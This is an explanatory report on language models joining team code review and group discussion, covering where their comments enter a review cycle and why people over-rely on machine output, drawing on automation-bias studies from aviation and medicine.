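# Language models as participants in team review and feedback, and the risk of over-reliance

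## What does it mean for a language model to take part in a team's review?

Large language models are computer programs that respond to text with text, using patterns learned from very large collections of writing. ChatGPT and Claude are the best-known products built on them. Most people first used such a model alone, to ask their own questions. Teams now also use models on shared work. Models comment on proposed changes to software, advise scientists who review each other's papers, and post in the channels where colleagues decide what to do next. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026) describes workplace AI as moving from single-user tools that wait for instructions towards multi-user systems that act unprompted.

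Much of this activity is review, in which other people read a piece of work before a team accepts it. A model can find mistakes that people miss, but it can also raise false alarms and overlook real faults, and it sounds as confident when it is wrong as when it is right. People over-rely on a model when they accept these mistakes, or check less because the model has already looked. A review without a model is a helpful starting point for seeing where over-reliance could arise.

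### An ordinary review cycle

Mara, an engineer at an imaginary online shop, has written forty lines of code for refunds. Customers may return goods up to and including the fourteenth day after delivery. Her code checks whether a return is in time and, if so, issues the refund. She cannot add the code directly to the shop's live program, so she opens a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues review before anyone merges it. Two colleagues, Tomas and Ines, review hers.

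The request has two faults. The code tests whether fewer than fourteen days have passed, so a customer who returns a parcel on day fourteen gets nothing. It also writes each customer's email address into a log file that an outside support firm can read. Tomas spots the date test and leaves a comment beside the line. Ines spots the log because she set up the support firm's access. She also asks why Mara kept an old line that treats gift-card orders separately, and Tomas answers that without it, customers could turn gift cards into cash. Mara corrects the two faults, Tomas and Ines read the new version and approve it, and the code goes live.

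This sequence of submitting, commenting, revising and deciding is called the review cycle, and it often repeats. Journals review scientific papers in much the same way.

When Mara submits her forty lines, she commits herself to the claim that they are ready, and everyone comments on the same version. The comments find errors, but they also spread knowledge within the team. Mara learns that outsiders read the log, and Ines learns about gift cards although nothing was wrong with that line. Revision lets the author fix what she accepts and contest what she doesn't, which gives her a chance to catch mistaken comments. The decision assigns responsibility. Once Tomas and Ines approve, their names are recorded next to Mara's, so people know whom to ask if refunds go astray in March.

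A new kind of reviewer could serve one of these purposes and fail at the others. For example, a program might find date errors but still leave the team with nobody to ask in March.

### Tool and participant

A model is a tool when it answers one person on request and its output enters the team's work only if that person passes it on. It is a participant when its output goes straight into the team's shared record or conversation, where others see it and respond to it. The same model can be either, and many cases fall between the two. These mixed cases differ in at least five ways.

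| Feature | Tool end | Somewhere between | Participant end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts the exchange | One person asks | A colleague tags the model in a shared thread | The model posts unprompted when a trigger fires |
| Who sees the output | The person who asked | The author and one reviewer | The whole team |
| Memory of earlier work | None beyond the current chat | A fixed file of team rules | A running record of past reviews |
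| Replies | The asker follows up in private | Colleagues react, but the model posts nothing further | Colleagues argue back and the model responds |
| Power over the work | None | It can offer a ready-made edit | It can change the code or approve it |

A system can resemble a tool on some rows of the table and a participant on others. An assistant that stores a year of one engineer's work is still a tool if it answers only her. A program that comments on every pull request is a participant, even if it has no memory and no vote. The Google system that Qadri and colleagues studied is near the right-hand column on most rows. It has its own account and a memory specific to each team, and it can send messages without being prompted.

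The memory row is the easiest to misread. In *Out of sync*, Nixon, Choi and colleagues (2026) put an artificial teammate called Alex Ivy into weekly sessions with student teams. It returned each time in the same role but did not remember individual students from earlier sessions. A model can therefore take part in a team's sessions regularly without remembering what happened in earlier ones.

A model can also influence a review without having the right to approve changes. *From Prompts to Context* (2026) grades AI involvement partly by how far the system shapes intermediate decisions, as opposed to carrying out bounded subtasks. For example, a model that sorts the changed files by supposed risk shapes the review by determining what Tomas reads while he is fresh.

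The definitions depend on visibility, meaning who can see the model's output. When several people see the same output, each can respond to it and to what the others did or didn't do about it. In *Same Team Label, Different Evidence*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) read 86 papers on people working with AI and found that only 20 specified who could see the AI's output. They picked the papers for variety, so this share is not an estimate for the whole field, but readers will often have to guess whether a given result concerns a tool or a participant.

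### The same pull request, with a model

Suppose first that Tomas uses a model as a private aid. He pastes Mara's code into a chat window and asks what is wrong with it. The reply correctly identifies an error about day fourteen, but it also wrongly says that the gift-card line is redundant and Mara can delete it. It doesn't mention the log. Tomas knows what the gift-card line is for, so he drops that point and writes up the date error in his own words. Ines, who has seen none of this, reads the code herself and finds the log.

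Tomas filtered the model's advice. If he had passed on the gift-card advice, Mara would have received it as his opinion and could have asked him for his reasons. The drawback of this arrangement is that nobody else knows a model contributed to the comment, so nobody else can allow for the kinds of mistakes that models make.

Now suppose the model has its own account and is a named reviewer. Mara opens her request, and the same two points appear publicly beneath it before either colleague has looked. She wants to resolve them before the others arrive, so she corrects the date test and, not knowing the history, deletes the gift-card line. Tomas and Ines each find two comments, both marked as resolved. Ines skims the code and approves it. The log goes live with the email addresses in it, and customers can now turn gift cards into cash.

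That outcome is avoidable. The bad advice reached Mara directly because it was visible to the whole team, but this also means Tomas can contradict it in front of everyone, and then Mara and Ines both learn why the line exists. They wouldn't have that chance if the advice stayed in his chat window. But the model's output now arrives before the human comments, and Mara may act on it before anyone with the relevant knowledge has read it.

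The decision step has also become less clear. Suppose a team requires two approvals. If the model's approval counts as one, only one human needs to approve. If it doesn't count, the model's comments have still shaped what the two human reviewers looked at.

### The dispute over "teammate"

Many writers would call the named reviewer a teammate. The University of Mannheim's *AI as a Team Member*, an article on team decisions, describes AI as becoming part of teams, no longer merely supporting them. Others think "teammate" is a great exaggeration.

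Nixon and colleagues argue that there is a real boundary between systems that take part in a team's activity and those that don't. In their view, a system takes part if it starts exchanges, keeps up a course of action over time and holds a stable role. Being able to generate language isn't enough, since an ordinary chat assistant can do that too. When a system that meets these criteria joins a team, it changes how the work is divided among the members.

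Cukurova makes the strictest objection in *What Do You Mean By 'Human-AI Collaboration'?*, drawing on older research into how people learn together. In that tradition, collaboration requires a partly symmetric and negotiated relationship, goals that both sides can renegotiate, a low and shifting division of labour, and live exchange in which each party models the other's understanding. The shop's named reviewer meets almost none of these conditions. It cannot negotiate the purpose of the refund code, and it has no model of what Ines knows about the log. Cukurova argues that most current interactions between people and AI are better described as consultation, governance, delegation or instruction. He sorts human-AI teaming into five levels, and only the highest begins to meet the traditional conditions. Nixon and colleagues cite this argument and accept much of it, so the two sides disagree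 less than their terms suggest.

Part of the disagreement is only about the meaning of "collaboration". *LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems* (2025), a survey, lists delegation and supervision as kinds of collaboration. If Mara's team instructs a model to check every pull request, the team is collaborating with the model in the survey's sense but only delegating to it in Cukurova's, even though the model does the same work under either definition.

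*Human-AI collaboration or obedient and often clueless AI in instruct, serve, repeat* (2025) argues that the limits lie in the models themselves, because developers tune them to carry out the instruction in a prompt, which makes them "followers, not partners". Alex Ivy doesn't fit that view well. It ran on an ordinary commercial model, and its initiative came from separate software that monitored the students' chat and determined when the agent should speak, for instance when a group agreed too quickly. Cukurova, despite his strictness, also holds that developers could choose to build most of the missing functions today. Initiative seems easier to add than mutual understanding. *The Collaboration Gap in Human-AI Work* (2026) offers a more practical test of mutual understanding, based on how much each side has to do to repair a misunderstanding. By that test, if Tomas has to correct the gift-card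 comment every month, the collaboration is weak, whatever the account is called.

For some researchers, whether an AI is a teammate depends on how people perceive it. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) treats perceived agency as the precondition for seeing an AI as a teammate. On that account, Ines might have a teammate in the same thread where Tomas has only a tool. In *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, Hughes and Habli (2026) doubt that anyone can apply such a criterion reliably. They sorted 54 experimental studies of "human-AI teams" by structure. In the largest group (18 studies), an AI gives advice and one human makes the final decision, and Hughes and Habli found it hard to explain how that AI is more than a tool. They estimate that 25 of the 54 studies would no longer qualify if the label required an AI that people perceive as a teammate and that has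 capabilities the humans lack.

There is also a practical objection about responsibility. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) summarises the position of the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, who wants designers to give up the image of the intelligent teammate and build "supertools" that people control. According to this summary, the teammate image leads to designs that imitate human sociability and leave it unclear who is responsible, while the supertool image leads to designs that make responsibility clear. This concern would remain even if everyone agreed on definitions. If colleagues treat the named reviewer as a third colleague, they may feel that it has taken on a third of the responsibility, even though an account cannot be responsible for anything. Qadri and colleagues use the word "teammate" for the products now on sale but state that they do not mean to imply personhood.

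Calling a model a "participant" assumes less than calling it a "teammate", and leaves most of this dispute open. Mara, Tomas and Ines received the gift-card comment whether or not its source shared their goals.

### Reliance, trust and two kinds of error

The terms for what went wrong at the shop are older than language models and draw heavily on research on automated cockpits. Reliance refers to how people behave. Over-reliance means accepting a model's output when it is wrong, as Mara does when she deletes the gift-card line, or skipping a check because the model took part, as Ines does when she skims code she would otherwise have read. Under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring output that is right, as Mara would have done if she had dismissed the comment about day fourteen because last week's comments were useless. Appropriate reliance means accepting output that is right and rejecting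 output that is wrong, as Tomas did in his chat window.

Over-trust is the belief that a system is more reliable than it is. Ines over-trusts the named reviewer if she thinks it catches privacy leaks as dependably as date errors. If she thinks so but still reads the log code out of habit, she over-trusts without over-relying. Someone else might know the model's limits and still approve its suggestions without checking them, because it is Friday evening and they want to go home.

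Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated suggestion over other available information, including one's own correct judgement. Mara's deletion is weak evidence of it, since she had little else to go on. Tomas is the clearer case. He knew what the line was for, saw that it had gone on the model's advice, and let the deletion stand. (Why people do this is a question for psychology.)

Two kinds of error can follow. A commission error means acting on a wrong suggestion from the machine, here by deleting the gift-card line. An omission error means missing a problem because the machine did not flag it, here the email addresses in the log. Omission errors are much harder to establish, because Ines might have overlooked the addresses even without a model. In the invented case we can rule this out because she found them in the first review, which had no model, but a real team has no second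 run to compare with.

Acceptance rates cannot show whether a team's reliance is appropriate. Suppose the named reviewer leaves a hundred comments in a month, ninety right and ten wrong. A team that accepts them all over-relies ten times, while a team that ignores them all under-relies ninety times. A third team accepts ninety and rejects ten. It made no mistakes if it rejected the ten wrong comments, but if it rejected ten right ones, it also accepted all ten wrong ones and made twenty mistakes at the same acceptance rate. A simple count also gives a clumsy variable name the same weight as a leaked email address, although the leak matters more to customers.

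Nixon and colleagues, following the automation researchers John Lee and Katrina See, describe appropriate reliance as calibration, in which people adjust their trust to the performance they observe. Tomas can use calibration to decide how much to check the model's comments in general, but even if he rightly believes that nine in ten are sound, he still has to work out which one is not.

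## Where can a model's output enter a review cycle?

How easily a team spots the one bad comment depends partly on when the comment arrives and who else sees it. A model can check Mara's refund code before she submits it, approve the finished version, or do one of several jobs in between. The table lists seven positions, roughly in the order a piece of work would reach them.

| Position | What the model receives | What it produces | Who sees the output |
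|---|---|---|---|
| Check before submission | The author's draft and the request behind it | Corrections and ready-made fixes | Usually the author alone |
| First reviewer | The submitted work | Comments, often tied to single lines | The author and all reviewers |
| Commentator on human reviews | A colleague's comment and the work it concerns | Advice on improving the comment | Usually the colleague who wrote it |
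| Summariser | The work, the discussion so far, test results | A short account of them | Anyone who opens the request |
| Discussion facilitator | The running conversation | Questions, reminders, invitations to quiet members | Everyone in the conversation |
| Drafter of a joint text | Several members' notes or comments | One text in the team's name | The whole team, then its readers |
| Approver | The final version and the earlier comments | An approval or a rejection | The whole team, and the software that merges the work |

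### From draft to approval

*Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) proposes a pull-request process that uses models at several of these points. The design has not been tested in an experiment, but the paper describes specifically what each job would involve.

In their design, a model writes a title and description before submission, links the draft to the request it is meant to fulfil, points out mistakes and suggests fixes. The author must confirm all this before colleagues see it. This early check takes none of the reviewers' time. But Mara doesn't know about the gift cards, and if she deletes the line now, Tomas will see the deletion and assume it was her own decision. A clean result can also lead to an omission error, because Mara may read her code less carefully before she sends it.

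Using a model as the first reviewer can lead to both commission and omission errors, as the shop example showed. Too many false alarms can instead make a team rely on the model too little. Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues (2025) interviewed engineers at the Swedish company WirelessCar for *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance*. One engineer said that a flood of false positives makes people ignore the feedback and miss the real issues.

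A model can also comment on human reviews, assessing the reviewers' comments instead of the code. Kamalı and colleagues propose having a model rate each comment for rudeness and usefulness while the reviewer is still typing. They cite a study of Microsoft's code in which 34.5% of review comments were not useful. The machine-learning conference ICLR has tried a similar agent on its peer reviewers. However, a reviewer may drop a good comment because the model rates it as trivial. Ines's question about the gift-card line taught her something she needed to know, but a model might well have given it a low usefulness score because it changed no code. Polishing a comment can also make its errors harder to notice.

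A summariser mostly creates a risk of omission errors. The design by Kamalı and colleagues bases the summary on four analyses: whether the change does what the request asked, how often the affected files have had bugs, what happens when the code runs in isolation, and which other parts of the program depend on it. That is more information than Ines would usually have. But a summary of Mara's code might accurately report that it tests the return date and issues the refund, and leave out the log. Ines could not tell from the summary that something was missing. She would have to open the code to find out, which the summary is meant to save her from doing.

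A model used as a facilitator supplies questions more than answers. If one question is whether anyone has tested the code on day fourteen, the team will probably do so. The risk is that the team will treat these questions as the complete list of things to discuss.

The risk with a joint text is that parts of it go unchecked. Suppose the refund fault went live, and a model merges notes from Mara, Tomas and Ines into one incident report. Each of them reads the part they know about and assumes the other two have checked the rest. If Tomas blamed the deleted line and Ines blamed the hurried approval, the report may give a cause that neither of them named.

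Using a model as the approver can remove the last human check on the work. Kamalı and colleagues propose that people keep this decision. A team that gives it to a model should at least check whether the same model also did the first review, since a model that missed a problem once will probably miss it again.

### Before or after the reviewer's own judgement

The positions determine what the model does, but a team still has to choose when its output appears. When the model is the first reviewer, the team can show its comments to Tomas and Ines as soon as they open the request, or withhold them until Tomas and Ines have written their own.

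Aðalsteinsson and colleagues tried two arrangements at WirelessCar with ten developers, each of whom reviewed two of the company's own pull requests. For one pull request, the model provided a summary and a list of concerns before the developer began. For the other, it responded only when the developer asked something. The model was OpenAI's o4-mini, which could search the whole code base and the original request. The researchers rotated which pull request went with which arrangement.

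The developers generally preferred the upfront review, especially for large changes and unfamiliar code. Some said they would rather ask on demand when they knew the code well or wanted full control. One worried about getting "a bit colored" by the model's list and missing something that wasn't on it. Another expected the upfront review to make the biggest difference for people who usually skim a change and approve it. That may be right, but they are also the least likely to check the model's output.

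This evidence consists of interviews and observers' notes. The researchers did not count which faults the developers found or missed, so the preference doesn't show that upfront reviews were better. Developers in the on-demand condition not only got advice later but also had to think up questions, and the researchers encouraged them to ask narrow ones instead of requesting an overall summary. The study therefore can't show whether the preference came from the timing of the advice or from having to ask for it.

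Two suggestions came from the developers themselves. One would give the upfront review to the author before submission. The other would have the human review first and then ask the model whether there are any further issues. At the shop, the human-first order would let Ines find the log before a list of other concerns could distract her. She would lose the early orientation that the developers liked, however. (Controlled experiments on safeguards have tested whether the order matters.)

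### On request or unprompted

A model that comments only on request can address only what someone thought to ask about. For example, if nobody suspects a problem with the log, nobody will ask the model who can read it. A model that comments unprompted could raise the issue anyway, but it would also interrupt people when it has nothing useful to add.

Whether a model comments unprompted or only when asked also affects how the team interprets its silence. If it comments on every pull request and posts nothing about privacy, Ines may assume there are no privacy problems. A model that nobody has asked doesn't give that impression. Unprompted comments might therefore catch more faults but also lead to more omission errors, in which reviewers miss faults because the model didn't flag them.

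### Private or public

In *tAIfa*, Almutairi, Bai and colleagues (2025) built an agent for the workplace chat program Slack. After each task, the agent read the team's conversation and computed simple measures, such as each person's share of the words. OpenAI's o1-preview combined these measures with its own assessment of how well members had used one another's expertise and kept to the topic. The agent then sent private advice to each member and a separate message about the team to everyone.

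The researchers tested it on 18 teams of three, who ranked items by their value for survival in three ten-minute tasks. Ten teams got the feedback and eight did not. By the last task, the teams with feedback talked for 8.8 minutes on average, against 6.5 for the others, and their members took 7.1 turns each, against 5.4. Their scores were also higher, at 56.7% against 45.8%, but with so few teams this difference could easily be chance. The teams with feedback also reported more effort over the three tasks. The result on talking time is less reliable than it looks, because the statistical test appears to count the three members of a team separately although they share one conversation.

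More talk did not clearly produce better rankings, which is unsurprising because the feedback concerned communication and offered no advice on survival. The experiment also cannot separate the effects of private and public feedback, because every team in the feedback group received both. One participant estimated that about 20% of the information was inaccurate. Team-mates can correct such a mistake in the public message, but the recipient of a private message has to notice it alone.

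### Advisory or binding

Most of the output so far has been advisory, so people can ignore it. A team can also make it binding by letting the model block a change until someone resolves its comment, or by counting its approval toward the approvals a change needs.

Wrongly blocking a change and wrongly approving one have very different consequences. If the model wrongly blocks the refund code, the team loses an afternoon and will probably notice why. If it wrongly approves the code, the emails go into the log and nobody finds out until a customer complains. Making the model's approval binding also writes over-reliance into the team's rules, so the team accepts every wrong approval even if everyone is careful. A team that wants some automation at the decision step could therefore let a model block changes and leave approval to people.

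Advisory output can become more binding without any change to the rules. For example, if Tomas has never overruled the model named as a reviewer, its comments decide the outcome in practice.

### How a system determines when to speak

Unprompted output needs some rule for when to appear. The simplest rule is a fixed schedule, as in tAIfa, which gives feedback after every task. People know when to expect the feedback, and it doesn't interrupt their work, but it comes too late to help with the task just finished.

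A team can instead set the model to respond to an event, such as a new pull request, a colleague tagging the model, or a pause in the chat. Such triggers suit code review well because submission is a clear event. They work less well in conversation, because a pause may mean that people are stuck or that they are reading.

Some systems therefore add a score. In the design by Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Proactive Conversational Agents with Inner Thoughts*, each new message or ten-second pause prompts a model to write several short candidate remarks, which they call thoughts. The model lists reasons for and against saying each one, then rates it from 1 to 5. The ratings draw on eight considerations from a study in which 24 people explained why they had spoken or kept quiet in their own group chats. Relevance came up most often, and others were urgency, missing information and leaving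 room for other people. The software then computes

score = 1.02ⁿ × Σ p(r) · r

where r is a possible rating, p(r) is the probability the model gives it, and n is the number of steps since the agent last spoke. A remark with a 60% probability of a 4 and a 40% probability of a 3 averages 3.6. If the threshold for speaking is 4, the agent stays quiet. After ten silent steps, the multiplier has grown to about 1.22, so an equally good remark scores about 4.4 and goes out. A separate threshold governs interruptions, when someone has put a question to another person.

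People preferred this agent to one that predicted the next speaker in over 82% of comparisons. They were judging social chat, though, where it makes sense for a participant not to stay silent too long. In a review, a long silence is a poor reason to comment. The threshold itself also involves a trade-off. A low one brings more false alarms, and a high one brings more silence that colleagues may mistake for approval. (A facilitator can also apply thresholds to the discussion itself, for example to how little one member has said.)

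Other systems have a model judge directly whether the group needs help. In *ProACT* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the model checks for eight kinds of breakdown, including a forgotten constraint, a discussion going in circles, and a commitment made before anyone has dealt with the risks. If it finds none, or if people are already fixing the problem, it posts nothing. Otherwise it follows instructions for that kind of breakdown and writes a short message to the group.

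Yang and colleagues tested this on 3,244 points in conversations, most of them from real software discussions and meetings. At half of these points, the reference label was silence, but OpenAI's GPT-5.4 still spoke at 39.3% of them under their method. Without the method it spoke every time, but that is a weak baseline because that version just wrote the next message. Language models produced most of the labels, and another model judged the results. No live team used the system. Yang and colleagues warn that people in real groups may defer to such an agent or treat its interventions as authoritative.

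*Jarvis* (2026) describes a spoken agent with a narrower job. It reads a shared document and speaks only when the group misses or misstates a fact in it. It first gives people a chance to correct the mistake themselves, and it shows its source on screen. If Tomas said that returns close after thirteen days, such an agent could wait for Mara to object and then display the line in the returns policy. Displaying the line makes the agent's output easy to check, but the agent could not have found the log unless a document specified who may read it.

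Models often speak too early in group conversations, even when they are given the message to deliver. *When Should AI Chime In?* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested their timing on 35 typed group conversations that 89 people held about trips, events and research. Afterwards the participants wrote 384 messages that could have helped, and marked the best moment for each message and the range of moments they would have accepted. Fifteen models then received the same messages and saw the conversations one turn at a time. They chose a moment that some participant had called ideal for only 19.0% of the messages. They spoke before any participant would have wanted the message in 46.4% of cases, and too late in 1.0%. When they could see the whole transcript, they chose an ideal moment 57.8% of the time, so much of the difficulty lies in not knowing what people will say next.

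Outsiders who faced the same live task did slightly better, at 23.7%, though they made only 192 placements and the gap could be chance. The models' written reasoning may help explain why they entered early. In about 93% of their justifications for speaking, they argued that the message was relevant at that point, and they almost never weighed whether to wait. These were casual chats and the participants judged with hindsight, so the numbers may not carry over to code review. If models do tend to comment early there too, that is unhelpful, because people see the comment before they have looked at the code themselves.

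### Two products for shared conversations

OpenAI brought ChatGPT into group conversations in November 2025. According to OpenAI's *Introducing group chats in ChatGPT* (2025), the model followed the conversation and used context to determine when to respond or stay quiet. People could also call it by name. It did not use anyone's personal memory or store new memories from the group. TechRadar's *ChatGPT enters the group chat globally* describes a more passive ChatGPT, which stayed out of an argument about dinner unless someone brought it in. OpenAI's announcement includes no figures on how often ChatGPT spoke unprompted.

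OpenAI is retiring group chats in ChatGPT, which it says will keep the product simple. *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT* states that nobody has been able to create or join one since July 9, 2026, but people can still read their old chats and, in most places, write in them for now.

Claude Tag is closer to the shop's named reviewer. *Introducing Claude Tag* (Anthropic, June 2026) describes it as a version of Claude that joins Slack channels. The company says everyone in a channel shares one Claude, so a colleague can see what it is working on and take over where someone else left off. It stores information from the channel for later work. If the team switches on "ambient" behaviour, it also posts unprompted, for example to flag news from another channel or revive a thread that has gone quiet. People can still message it privately, and it then works as a tool in this report's sense.

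The memory could preserve mistakes as well as useful facts. According to Anthropic's documentation, anyone in a channel can change what Claude has saved there by telling it to. If Mara told it that the gift-card line was obsolete, that claim could shape its comments on later changes, even after she had forgotten the conversation. Administrators can view, edit and delete the memory, according to Anthropic's support pages. Anthropic says that removing Claude from a channel does not delete the memory, which returns if someone adds Claude again.

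Administrators also get a log of everything Claude has done and who requested each task. The log would help the shop work out in March where a change came from, but it wouldn't show whether anyone had checked the change.

Claude Tag's role in Anthropic's own reviews is less clear. According to the launch post, an internal version creates 65% of the product team's code. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic launches Claude Tag, a tool that works like a virtual employee*, instead reports Cat Wu, a head of product at the company, as saying that Claude Tag is "approving and incorporating" 65% of the code changes the team submits. Both figures come from the company, and neither account explains how Anthropic counted. If Nolan's version is right, the model approves about two-thirds of the team's changes. The launch post is probably the safer guide because it is the company's own wording, and under its version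 people may still review everything the model writes.

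## Why do people accept a machine's wrong output?

Reviewing everything a model writes helps only if the reviewers notice its mistakes. In the 1990s, when computers were taking over more of the work in aircraft cockpits, psychologists began measuring how often people miss a machine's mistakes. Their experiments are decades older than language models, but they have an advantage over most recent work because they compare people who have a computer aid with people who don't.

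### Students and pilots with a computer aid

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested students on a simple flight simulator. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, details an experiment with the same design and results. Each of 80 students used a joystick to keep a symbol lined up with a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever a gauge went into its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on a map.

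Half the students had only the gauges and the map. The other half also had a computer aid that announced these events and told them which button to press. The researchers told this second group that the aid could miss events or give wrong instructions, but that the gauges and the map were always accurate.

Each student faced 100 events. The aid failed to announce six of them and gave the wrong instruction for another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). The comparison group makes these omission errors unusually convincing because it shows that people could easily spot the events without the aid.

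Commission errors were even more frequent. Students followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, or 65%, although the gauges or the map contradicted each one. Nearly a quarter of the students followed all six.

The aid still improved the students' results overall. Those who had it responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, against 83.7 for the others, because they did much better on the 88 events that the aid got right. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011), a review of research on decision aids, mainly in healthcare, similarly reports that most studies find the aids improve performance, but that people often fail to recognise the new errors that come with them. A team that uses a model could therefore do better on average and still miss problems it used to catch.

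The students over-relied on the aid even though, on average, they underestimated its reliability. They thought it announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%, so blind faith doesn't explain their errors. Reminding people that a model makes mistakes may therefore do little good, because they may already know this.

Professional pilots made the same kind of error. Aviation Today (2000) describes trials in which pilots flew simulated trips from Los Angeles to San Francisco and received a false warning of an engine fire. The researchers had reminded them beforehand that five other indicators would also show a fire. Almost all of the pilots shut down the engine, yet on a questionnaire afterwards they said that the warning alone wasn't enough to diagnose a fire and that it would be safer to leave the engine running.

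Errors like those in the simulator also occur in hospitals, where lives can be at stake. *Black Box Warning*, a paper about language models in infectious-disease medicine, cites a study of software that reads heart traces. When the software wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, clinicians accepted the diagnosis in a quarter of cases. In 10% of cases, the mistake led to unnecessary drugs.

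### Effort and attention

The simplest explanation is that people want to save effort. Skitka told Aviation Today that people like to take shortcuts, and an aid that is nearly always right makes it tempting to stop checking the gauges. She also compared the aid to a team member. People tend to put in less effort when they share a task, a tendency psychologists call social loafing, and they may do the same when they share it with a computer.

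Some of the students' answers support this. Those who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility followed more of its wrong instructions, with a correlation of 0.66. But they answered after the task, so some may have been making sense of what they had already done. Two other results fit less well. Students with the aid reported working just as hard as the others, and they were no better at the joystick task. If the aid saved them effort, they didn't notice the saving or use it to do better at the joystick task.

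*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, argues that people neglect automated tasks when they have several things to do at once. Their attention is limited, so they move it to whatever seems to need it most, and a task that a machine already handles rarely seems to. On this account, a person who misses a gauge hasn't weighed up whether checking it is worth the effort. Someone may even look straight at the gauge without noticing that it contradicts the computer.

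The flight experiment suits this account because the joystick task never stopped. More direct evidence comes from breast screening. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes a study that tracked the eyes of ten British screening readers as they examined 60 sets of images with and without prompts from an AI system. On cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. Their eye movements changed only when the prompts were incorrect. The study was small and used an unusually high share of cases that the AI got wrong, so the drop may not be as large in ordinary screening. But it suggests that a missing prompt changes where people look, which would have to happen for Ines to miss the log.

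Skitka's second experiment gives another reason to treat the two explanations separately. In it, 144 students used the aid under different instructions. Telling them that they must verify everything the aid recommended made no clear difference, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each recommendation. Students who learned about omission and commission errors in advance followed fewer wrong recommendations, an average of 2.59 of six against 3.84 for students with ordinary training. But they still missed just as many of the events that the aid failed to announce. A bad suggestion is easier to guard against than a missing one because people know where to look.

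### Anchoring, expertise and fluent prose

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. A mammogram study that Sánchez describes shows that a suggested answer can have a strong effect. Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating on the standard scale for breast images. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

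| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These drops overstate the harm done by wrong suggestions because they are measured against accuracy with right ones, so each drop also includes the loss of a helpful hint. The suggestions were also wrong much more often than they would be from a product in clinical use. Still, most radiologists in every group would have done better to ignore the wrong suggestions, since even the very experienced readers got fewer than half of these mammograms right.

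Anchoring would explain this result, because the radiologists saw a rating before they had settled on their own. But they may instead have deferred to what they took to be an expert system, which had just been right ten times in a row. The study can't separate the two explanations. To separate them, researchers would have to show the same suggestion to some people before they form a view and to others afterwards. If anchoring were the only cause, the second group should mostly keep their own answers.

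The evidence about deference is better. The inexperienced radiologists followed wrong suggestions most often, as we would expect if people defer when they are unsure of themselves. Sánchez also reports an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. This implies that a computer doesn't need more authority than a human expert to mislead people, although Skitka had suggested that people treat computers as authority figures and think them smarter than themselves.

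Unlike gauges and ratings, language models can give well-written explanations. Suppose the comment on Mara's pull request says that she can safely remove the extra line because an earlier check already covers gift cards. It reads like the work of someone who knows the code. A human colleague would probably have looked for the earlier check before writing that. Mara has therefore learned to treat such comments as a sign of care, but a model can write the same comment when no such check exists.

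*Black Box Warning* predicts that because clinicians tend to defer to automated aids, they will overlook this kind of error in language models. I think this is probably true in software too, but the evidence is limited.

Sánchez considers it plausible that fluent, confident language makes over-reliance worse, but none of the studies in the review tested this directly. A good test would show people the same error in polished and in clumsy wording and compare how many accept each version.

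People may also accept fluent explanations because they are slow to check. Sánchez suggests that this could explain why AI has helped more with images than with open-ended diagnosis. When software flags a spot on a mammogram, the reader can look at the spot. In a Swedish trial of 105,934 women, AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women. Checking a model's proposed diagnosis, by contrast, takes much the same reasoning as making one from scratch. Nobody has tested this explanation either.

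### When is a check worth its cost?

Checking every comment thoroughly would use up the time that the model was supposed to save. A simple rule is to check when the expected saving is greater than the cost:

p × d × L > c

Here p is the chance that the output is wrong, d is the chance that the check finds the error, L is the loss that finding the error would prevent, and c is the cost of the check.

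Suppose acting on a wrong comment leads to 300 minutes of repairs for the shop. A check takes Mara 10 minutes and finds 80% of errors. If 5% of the model's comments are wrong, a check saves an average of 0.05 × 0.8 × 300 = 12 minutes, which is more than it takes. If only 2% are wrong, it saves 0.02 × 0.8 × 300 = 4.8 minutes, and Mara should skip it. The check breaks even when about 4.2% of comments are wrong.

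Skipping a check can therefore be rational. At an error rate of 2%, checking a hundred comments would take Mara 1,000 minutes and save only 480. If she doesn't check, she will accept about two wrong comments. Each is a case of over-reliance by the definition used so far, even though her policy of not checking is sound.

The policy becomes over-reliance if she misjudges p. She may have learned to trust the model from its comments on dates, which are easy to get right. Perhaps 2% of all its comments are wrong, but 20% of its comments about old code are wrong when nobody wrote down the code's purpose. Checking a comment of that kind, such as the one about the gift-card line, saves 48 minutes on average.

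The policy also becomes over-reliance if someone else bears the loss, L. Suppose the shop would lose 300 minutes to a leak of customers' email addresses, but Ines would lose only 20. At an error rate of 5%, a ten-minute check saves her less than one minute. If she thinks only of herself, she will skip it even when she knows exactly how often the model is wrong. She might do the check if she had to share the loss or if checking were much quicker.

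The value of d can change too. A tired skim that finds 30% of errors saves only 4.5 minutes at an error rate of 5%, so it isn't worth spending ten minutes on. People may also get worse at checking if they rarely do it. Sánchez cites a study of 19 endoscopists in Poland whose clinics introduced AI. In examinations without AI, their detection rate for precancerous growths fell from 28.4% before the introduction to 22.4% after it. The study only compared the two periods, over a few months, so something else may have caused the fall.

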